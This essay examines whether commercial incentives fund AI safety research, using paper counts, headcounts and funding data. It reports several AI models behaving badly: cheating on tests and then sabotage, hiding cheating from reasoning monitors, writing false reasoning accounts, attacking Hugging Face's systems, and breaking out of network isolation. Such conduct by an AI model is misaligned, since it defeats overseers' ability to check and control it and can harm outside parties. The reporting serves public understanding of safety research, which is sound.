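If the reward model gives two attempts equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. The AI system then trains on the reward model's scores, so people don't have to watch every attempt. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

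Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied RLHF to GPT-3, a language model that was good at continuing a text but often failed to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings.
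3. GPT-3 practised giving answers that the reward model scored highly.

The team called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A model less than a hundredth of the size is far cheaper to run, so OpenAI would have had good reason to pay for this research even if it had cared nothing about safety.

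Safety improved too, but unevenly. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. It did not do significantly better on two tests of social bias. Commercial incentives would produce roughly this pattern, because customers suffer directly from invented facts but may never notice a bias against somebody else. Two tests are not much evidence, though. InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests. The team called this decline an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in some of the kind of training originally used for GPT-3.

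OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and launched it in November 2022. By the following summer, RLHF was already very common, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*.

RLHF solves only part of the problem that the 2017 paper raised. It trains a model to give answers that people like, which are not always true. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, which teaches models to flatter. People also can't reliably rate work they don't understand. As long as customers are happy with the answers, a company gains little in the short run from solving either problem.

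### Safety tests that better models pass anyway

Separate funding for safety would hardly matter if every gain in capability also made models safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely models' capability matched their results on the tests researchers were using to measure safety. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

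| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats people of different groups alike | 33% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It does not favour stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids ruthless behaviour in text games | −50% |
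| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first three tests in the table tracked capability at least as closely as capability tests usually do. A company could train a larger model, report its higher scores on these tests and call that progress in safety. Ren and colleagues named this "safetywashing".

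A high correlation with capability suggests that the improvement would have come without a safety budget. The improvement is still useful, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people. Sycophancy, however, got worse as models became more capable, so reducing it probably requires somebody to pay for the work. These correlations can't fully separate the effect of capability from the effect of who built the model, since the developers with the best models may also have done the most safety training.

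Later results are more mixed for AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models read records of what agents did and judge which were unsafe. The headline score had a 76% correlation with scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 16%. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline score.

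Which models looked safest also depended on the benchmark. Of 18 models, the small Llama-3.1-8B did best on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. This may be partly because it was too weak to complete many tasks of any kind. It was also the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. A company that wants to look safe therefore has some choice about which result to publish.

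Greater capability doesn't reliably make newer models safer either. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in people's lives, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than gains in general capability would have predicted. So funding safety research can still produce improvements that capability gains alone would not.

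### What the leading companies published

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only technical research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. For each topic, they considered whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful.

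| Topic | Papers | Share | Commercial reasons for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Attracts researchers, but most customers won't notice |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Lets customers use AI where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Supports claims that a model is safe, unless it fails |
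| Reducing attempts to gain power | 3 | 4% | May make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Makes answers more reliable, but much of the work is theoretical |
| Safety by design: systems built to be safe from the start | 2 | 3% | Pays off late, if at all |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Helps with privacy law but adds little usefulness |
| Model organisms: models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them | 1 | 1% | Risks bad publicity and legal liability |
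| Multi-agent safety: dangers from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% | Blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control: limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | 0% | Implies that the company distrusts its own model |

Work on human feedback was the largest category and had the clearest commercial benefit. Even within this category, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that were nearly ready to use. They expected less investment in ideas such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments to help a person judge a question too hard to judge alone.

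Interpretability fits the commercial explanation less well. Its benefits to customers were indirect, yet almost a quarter of the papers were about it, and Anthropic wrote most of those. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's values and history. They left companies' values out of their analysis because it was unclear how values would affect the choice of topics, and because growing financial stakes might weaken those values.

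Their account of model organisms explains why a company might avoid research even if it is cheap. If a company has shown that its kind of model can deceive people, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent when one of its models later does so. Such research could also strengthen the case for regulation. The public benefits from knowing about a danger, but the company that discovers it has to pay for the research and may also face legal costs as a result.

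Companies also have a reason to design easy safety evaluations, because they gain from being able to say that their models passed. Hiring outside testers helps only partly, since testers who want to be hired again have a reason not to be too strict. The public may therefore get less protection than a large number of papers on evaluations would suggest.

The count certainly missed some work. It included no papers on multi-agent safety, but DeepMind had published relevant research on interacting AI systems, which fell outside the search rules. Companies may also keep research on robustness secret so that attackers can't learn from it.

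### Three predictions from 2024

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, though they said Anthropic might continue its work on model organisms.

They seem to have been too pessimistic about model organisms. In 2023, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was building a version of Claude that would secretly try to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Vox reports that his colleague Jared Kaplan thought RLHF might remove the deception. In January 2024, Hubinger and his colleagues published a paper showing that models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after safety training.

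More such work followed. In March 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had teams of researchers try to find it. In June 2025, OpenAI published research on why training a model to give bad answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave more widely. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. This work probably grew because companies had begun to see similar behaviour in their real models, which made the research useful to them.

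The prediction about multi-agent safety was more accurate at first. Strauss and colleagues, whose data run to March 2025, found that companies had published notably little on the safety of AI agents, although agents were already an important product. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Distributional AGI Safety*, on the dangers from large groups of cooperating agents. One paper doesn't show that the topic is no longer neglected, but companies now have more reason to study it because they sell agents that have to work with other agents.

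Safety by design still gets most of its support from outside companies. The leading companies continue to build their main models with deep learning, the method that researchers in this field hope to replace or put on firmer foundations. The British government's research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to a programme on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a donor-funded non-profit that aims to build safer kinds of AI.

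These examples can show that companies have begun research on a topic, but not what share of their research it gets. Measuring that share would require repeating the 2024 count with the same rules.

### Companies compared with universities

Strauss and colleagues found that safety made up a larger share of companies' research than of universities' research, which suggests that companies don't simply neglect it. They examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six leading American universities. With the help of OpenAI's models, they classified 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability.

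| | Safety and reliability | Other papers | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 383 | 2,157 | 2,540 | 15% |
| Universities | 795 | 6,104 | 6,899 | 12% |

The second group of papers must leave out the safety papers, because the four numbers for safety and other papers add up to exactly 9,439. The original table labels this group "All Generative AI", and dividing by its numbers alone would give 18% and 13%. When Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, the shares were 16% and 12%.

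Companies therefore don't neglect safety in their published papers, but they may still neglect it in money or effort. They keep much of their best capability research secret, and every capability paper they withhold raises safety's share of the published papers. If the five companies had also written 1,000 unpublished capability papers and no unpublished safety papers, safety's share of all their papers would be about 11%. The definition of safety is also broad enough to include making models "functional" and "helpful", which any seller would want to do.

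Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-stakes uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. At least one of these words appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The search covered all the papers, not just those on safety, and would have missed any that used different words. Both figures are low, so company incentives can't be the whole explanation. Universities had little access to records of how people use commercial models, which made such research hard.

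Companies wrote 30% of all the papers, after credit was divided among authors, but their share varied a great deal by subject. They wrote 24 of the 52 papers about accuracy (46%), but only eight of the 61 about misinformation (13%). A model's factual errors harm its customers, whereas misinformation mostly harms people who read it elsewhere. Six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, and none of them covered addiction or the relationships that people form with chatbots. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they are consistent with companies mainly studying problems that lose them customers.

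Strauss and colleagues think companies study speculative future risks at the expense of the harm that products do now. They blame commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, their term for a focus on unlikely but catastrophic dangers. Delaney and colleagues worry more about gaps in research on future catastrophes. Both could be right. A company can neglect present harms that might lead to lawsuits, and it can neglect future harms because studying them brings in no revenue. But if concern about catastrophe leads a company to do research with little commercial value, its choices depend on more than profit.

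### Safety products that customers buy

Some AI safety work has paying customers outside the AI labs. A bank that gives a chatbot access to its accounts needs protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the AI system reads. If the system obeys and sends out private data, the bank loses money and customers, so it will pay for guardrails, which filter what goes into and comes out of a model, and for tests that look for weaknesses.

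Large security companies have been buying start-ups that make these products. In April 2025, Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI. That September, F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI for $180 million, Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, and CrowdStrike agreed to buy Pangea. In March 2026, OpenAI also agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose software lets developers test their AI applications for security flaws.

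Investors have also backed companies that test and study the models themselves. Irregular tests advanced models for dangerous hacking abilities and works with laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic. It announced $80 million in funding in September 2025. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and another $150 million in February 2026. One of its projects helped biologists find out what an AI model had learned from DNA. So interpretability can earn money as a scientific tool, and the same methods might later help detect deception.

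These deals show that security and testing have a market, but not that the market covers every danger. The bank has little reason to pay for a test of whether its chatbot's model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the developer, a government or a charity has to pay for it.

Project Glasswing is a mixed case. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. These included large technology companies, which have strong commercial reasons to secure their own products. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Volunteers who maintain open-source software often have no budget for security, even when thousands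 of companies depend on their code, so the donations and credits helped protect people who would not have been customers. The programme also brought Anthropic publicity and potential customers, so its motives were probably partly commercial.

Customers can also punish a company for its safeguards. The retrained biology classifier was one of Anthropic's responses to complaints about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that some users could also expect about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Customers notice when a harmless request is refused but never see the attacks that a safeguard prevents, so their complaints only push companies to loosen safeguards.

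The largest customers can put the most pressure on AI companies. After a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, the US Defense Department reduced its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, although critics thought its agreement left the military a lot of freedom. A company can lose a sale over a safeguard that protects the public, even when the buyer understands what the safeguard does.

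### When an unsafe model can't be sold

Dangerous behaviour can also prevent a sale, and then the company loses money until it finds a solution. OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also introduced new safety practices. At the start of September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. This let the company sell most of what the model could do without first making all of it safe.

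Restricting one ability is less useful if the whole model is hard to control. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would find a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

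Mills's sources described two main problems. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for doing well on tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat, including by getting round safety restrictions. Second, researchers used to catch such behaviour by reading the reasoning that models wrote before acting, but the most advanced models sometimes leave it out or write a false account that satisfies the people checking it.

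A company in this position has a strong financial reason to fund alignment research, because it has already spent heavily on the model and can't earn the full return until it can trust the model's behaviour. The research may protect strangers, but the company doesn't need to care about them to pay for it. This incentive is the best argument that the market will fund work even on severe risks, and it could matter more than reputation or current regulation.

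The incentive works only if management believes the model is unsafe and is willing to wait. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits first. Fortune (2026) reports similar concerns from a researcher who resigned from Anthropic. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, although they had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

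### Solving the problem or passing the test

A company decides whether to release a model based on evidence of safety, which it can produce without making the model safe. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month. Making it safe would take six months, while adjusting it until it passes the company's tests would take one. The quick route earns an extra $5 billion. If a serious failure after release would cost the company $20 billion, the slow route is more profitable only if it lowers the chance of such a failure by more than 25 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the damage to everyone else, which could be far greater than $20 billion.

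A team can get an unsafe model through safety tests without deliberately cheating. If each superficial fix has an independent 5% chance of getting the model through, a team that tries 20 has a 64% chance that at least one will succeed. The team may then believe it has solved the problem. Using the same tests to train a model and to judge it makes this mistake more likely.

OpenAI demonstrated the danger in an experiment published in March 2025. A model was cheating on programming tasks, and its plans to cheat appeared in its written reasoning. When researchers penalised it for writing down such plans, much of the cheating continued but no longer showed in the reasoning. A company that checked only the reasoning would have concluded that the training had worked.

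Outside rules can create the same incentive. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the start-up founder Siméon Campos warns that laboratories might game any benchmarks that a government uses to regulate them. Tests are still useful, since a company that faces none has even less need to fix a hidden fault, but requiring companies to pass a test helps only to the extent that the test can detect the danger.

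Companies do have some commercial reasons to look for a real solution. Customers give agents access to their files and systems for long tasks, so a fault that stays hidden in a short test may soon show up in use. A superficial fix that fails in the first week could cost a company more than delaying the release would have, and a company that found a reliable method could sell models without the restrictions its rivals still needed. Like reputation, these incentives are weaker for rare faults, because a model that misbehaves only when it has a chance to do serious damage could earn money for years before anyone finds out.

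A company can also benefit from a model without selling it, which reduces the financial pressure to make that model safe enough for customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model that staff used heavily for programming and for producing data, alongside the company's Mythos 5. Anthropic said it built Model 2 as an experiment and never intended to release it, so this was not a case of safety blocking a sale.

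Unreleased models can harm outsiders too. During internal testing, one attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A rule that applies only at release would not have prevented this. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal research model broke through the barriers isolating it from outside networks. OpenAI now requires its teams to keep the training of frontier models separate from the internet and to assess risks at several stages of development.

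## How much goes into AI safety compared with AI capabilities?

Safety gets a small share of AI research by every available measure, but the size of that share varies by measure. About one in twelve papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2026 dealt with safety. Anthropic says safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in one week of July 2026. Charitable grants for AI safety in 2025 came to less than 0.2% of what four large technology companies spent on buildings and equipment. These figures count different things, and some are several years older than others in a field that changed quickly after 2023.

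### Papers

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 AI safety articles came out between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Safety research about quadrupled over that period, but its share stayed small because the rest of AI research grew too.

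ETO defined AI safety very broadly, including AI security and related concerns. It trained a machine learning model to find matching articles in a large academic database, and it warns that the model sometimes picks the wrong ones. The results leave out articles published only in Chinese and any research that companies kept private.

The figures also seem to shift when ETO updates its data. Its first estimate put American authors on 30% of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. Later tables, for 2019 to 2024, list only 11,829 such articles. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number, since the field was growing fast, so ETO probably changed its data or how it classifies articles. Baidu ranks tenth among companies in those tables with only 76 safety articles in six years, yet OpenAI and Anthropic don't make the top ten. They publish mainly on their own websites, which a database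 of academic articles covers poorly.

A count at three large machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) gives a higher share. It covers the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four labels: AI safety, reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026. The main flaw is that the count includes only accepted conference papers, while much safety research appears as workshop papers, preprints, company reports or blog posts.

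*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including three on AI ethics. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. This supports the first conference count less strongly than it seems to, because the two studies could easily share mistakes. They have three conferences in common, and both used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

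### Why the counts of papers disagree

ETO defines safety more broadly than the conference counts do, which should make its percentage higher. But that percentage is a share of all AI research, including, for example, a hospital's study of software that reads X-rays. The conferences concentrate on new methods, and many of their papers are now about large language models, the subject of most current safety research.

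The years covered matter at least as much. In Silva's data for 2020 to 2023, only 320 of 34,617 papers, or 0.9%, were about safety. That is less than half of ETO's 2% for nearly the same years, as expected given Silva's narrower definition. Silva's conference figure rose above ETO's only when safety papers multiplied in 2024. Quoting 2% as the present share means relying on data that end just before the largest increase.

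Even within a single year, the share of research that counts as safety depends heavily on the definition. Silva defines safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. He puts discrimination and privacy under ethics, and the reliability of ordinary AI systems in its own category. In 2025 there were 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers. Someone who regards a biased hiring system as unsafe could combine the two and report a share of 12.4% instead of 6.4%. Strauss and colleagues used a broader definition of safety and reached 15% for companies' papers on generative AI.

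The number of papers counted as safety research also depends on how central safety has to be. Silva's first pass labelled 3,172 papers as safety. A second pass removed nearly a third of them because they mentioned safety only as a side issue, which left 2,182. When a model from another developer repeated the second pass on a sample of safety and ethics papers, its decisions about which to keep matched the original ones 85% of the time. Some of those matches would occur by chance, because both models kept most papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46.

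Silva's larger objection to the definition is that most companies' policies trigger safeguards for catastrophic harms, such as biological weapons or loss of control, while research on harm to Black communities is classed as ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and none named Black communities. Silva acknowledges that the rules for sorting papers produce part of this result. But the papers' vocabulary, which doesn't depend on those rules, shows the same pattern. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

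### What the safety papers are about

The two conference counts found a similar mix of topics:

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training: training models to behave as intended | 457 | 398 |
| Red-teaming: attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 422 |
| Robustness to hostile inputs | 298 | 127 |
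| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight: helping people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge | 164 | 113 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| All safety papers, including other topics | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers in Silva's count. Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Silva remarks that the field's peer-reviewed research contains almost nothing about the catastrophes used to make the public case for AI safety.

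That may be too harsh, because companies report many tests for dangerous capabilities in the documents they publish with new models, and researchers may have good reason not to publish details of how a model could help make a weapon. Interpretability papers might also turn out to help detect deceptive models. Still, few of the 6.4% of papers that are about safety directly study how to prevent a disaster, though a reader might assume that most do.

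Most of the growth in safety papers has come from outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a visible link to an AI safety organisation, training programme or funder on a fixed list, which included the main AI companies. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available had one. Papers without a link made up about 85% of the increase. The search covered only first-page affiliations and the beginning of the acknowledgements. It probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which is too few to change this result.

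The number of safety papers in Silva's data rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025, but effort to reduce risk may not have risen as much. Safety may have become a normal academic subject, as one would expect once hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. Some researchers may also have started calling their existing work safety because the label had become popular. Titles and abstracts don't show which of these happened.

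### What companies publish

Company websites look like a better source on company research. A January 2026 tally of the three leading companies covered 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page. A language model used the titles to identify which ones were about safety. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety.

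Readers soon found problems with the tally. It left out Anthropic's separate alignment website, the only place the company puts many of its safety findings. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research in other sciences, which makes its safety share look low even if it gives language model safety as much attention as its rivals do. The tally also counted a blog post announcing a product the same as two years of laboratory work.

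The most damaging reply was that companies publish much of their safety research but little of their best capability research, which inflates safety's share, as in the count by Strauss and colleagues. Suppose a company completes 90 capability projects and ten safety projects, and publishes ten of the capability projects and eight of the safety projects. Safety is 10% of its research but 44% of its publications. Even the trend over time is unreliable, because if the company then publishes only two capability projects, safety's share of publications rises to 80% with no change in the research itself.

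The tally's author recommended a different source, the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The index grades companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and technical research. In the latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic came first overall, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and led in five of the six areas. The grades help readers compare companies' practices, but they do not show how much any company spends.

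### People

The best-known headcount, from September 2025, puts the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, a measure that counts part-time work as a fraction of a full-time job. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. In 2022, the figures were about 300 and 100.

The compiler reached these totals by using an AI search tool to find organisations, visiting their websites and estimating how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list has 70 organisations, including Anthropic (an estimated 40 FTEs), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15) and the UK's AI Security Institute (50).

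A university researcher in technical safety objected that this counts only people employed at organisations known for AI safety, and that the field is much larger. It leaves out someone who spends half the week on alignment methods and half on ordinary language model research, as well as many academics who work on safety full-time but call it something else. The conference papers support this objection. About 800 of the safety papers accepted in 2026 had no visible link to a safety organisation or funder, so a list of such organisations misses many of the people who write them.

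The list also overcounts in places. It includes 25 FTEs for a Cambridge centre that studies many aspects of AI, though a staff member guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the most powerful systems. It also includes one organisation twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. These errors are probably smaller than the omissions.

The numbers for companies are especially doubtful, because the compiler inferred them largely from research agendas and publications. The companies declined to provide figures for Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mint's full reprint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai instead searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI,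 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

Glass.ai tried to count generously, including people with vague job titles, fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounties, who are paid for reporting flaws. But the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research. If half of the 11,000 worked in research and engineering, safety's share of that group would be nearly 7%.

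Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, three times as many as on the September 2025 list. Anthropic said even this figure "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because all its main teams do safety work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also said the estimates were too low, but none of the three companies supplied a better number. Their objection is plausible, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may work on a product team, but it is also convenient for the companies because outsiders can't check it.

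Company headcounts can also change within weeks. Late in 2026 Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff. If Glass.ai's count of 119 was roughly right, the transfers more than doubled the number of safety staff. But some of these people will protect the company's models and trade secrets from theft, and anyone counting carefully would have to decide whether to include them all.

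### Money

Charities publish more about their spending on AI safety than companies do. A public list of funders gives these estimates:

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
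| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |

Smaller funders add less than $25 million a year, bringing the totals to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, so giving may have more than tripled in a year. Some money is counted twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds a group that makes its own grants, but the list's compiler doubts that this changes the overall picture much.

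The 2026 column is less certain because much of it is projected from plans or early spending. Longview's figure is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people in the same programme as model safety. But Coefficient Giving's $400 million for 2025 may be too low, since it covers only the grants it made public.

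One donor, Coefficient Giving, supplied more than 70% of the 2025 total. Yet the conference papers credit it, under its old name, only 120 times in eight years, or in about 5% of the safety papers. That count is a weak sign of how much its money achieves, because the donor also funds policy work, training and research that never goes to a conference.

Governments also fund AI safety, but their budgets are hard to add to a single year's grants. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and ARIA's £59 million safety programme runs over several years. According to the September 2025 headcount, Britain's institute had 75 full-time-equivalent staff across technical and policy work, the European Union's AI Office had 50, and the American equivalent had about 10. Much of these bodies' work is testing or regulation, which a strict count of research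 would exclude.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together reported roughly $400 billion of capital spending in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. Charitable grants for AI safety that year came to about 0.14% of that total.

Comparing capital spending with safety grants is a bad way to measure how research money is divided between safety and capabilities. Capital spending buys buildings and chips that will serve customers for years, including some with no interest in AI. The grants also leave out what companies themselves spend on safety, which may be the largest part of the safety total.

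Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It spent $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude.

Anthropic's future commitments are far larger. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term purchases and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion and notes that some agreements are conditional and may cost less. This money can't all be counted as capabilities spending, since the same chips can run safety experiments.

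Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company spends on safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It did say that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on the company's safety investments were unclear. Most other companies disclose no more than this.

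### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years", an unusually specific commitment of computing power.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that share. It got far less in the regular quarterly budgets, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

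The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. It covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year after that, 20% of the 2023 amount would be just 2.5% of the total by 2026, and 5% of the 2023 amount would be about 0.6%. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while safety's share of its computing power shrank.

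The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model and put more emphasis on testing models under development.

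Some of the old team continued similar projects elsewhere in OpenAI, and the company set up a safety and security committee. But *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported former employee Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that the number of staff working on the long-term safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16 during 2024. This was one critic's estimate, and it left out people who worked on the safety of existing products. In a later New Yorker profile, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman attributed the departures to his "vibes" not fitting with much traditional AI safety work.

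In another reorganisation, at the end of July 2026, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe, and gave the work to senior staff in separate teams. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* attributes the news to the Financial Times. Closing a team makes its work harder to count, because there is no longer a budget or a list of members to compare with the previous year's, but it does not prove that the company does less of that work.

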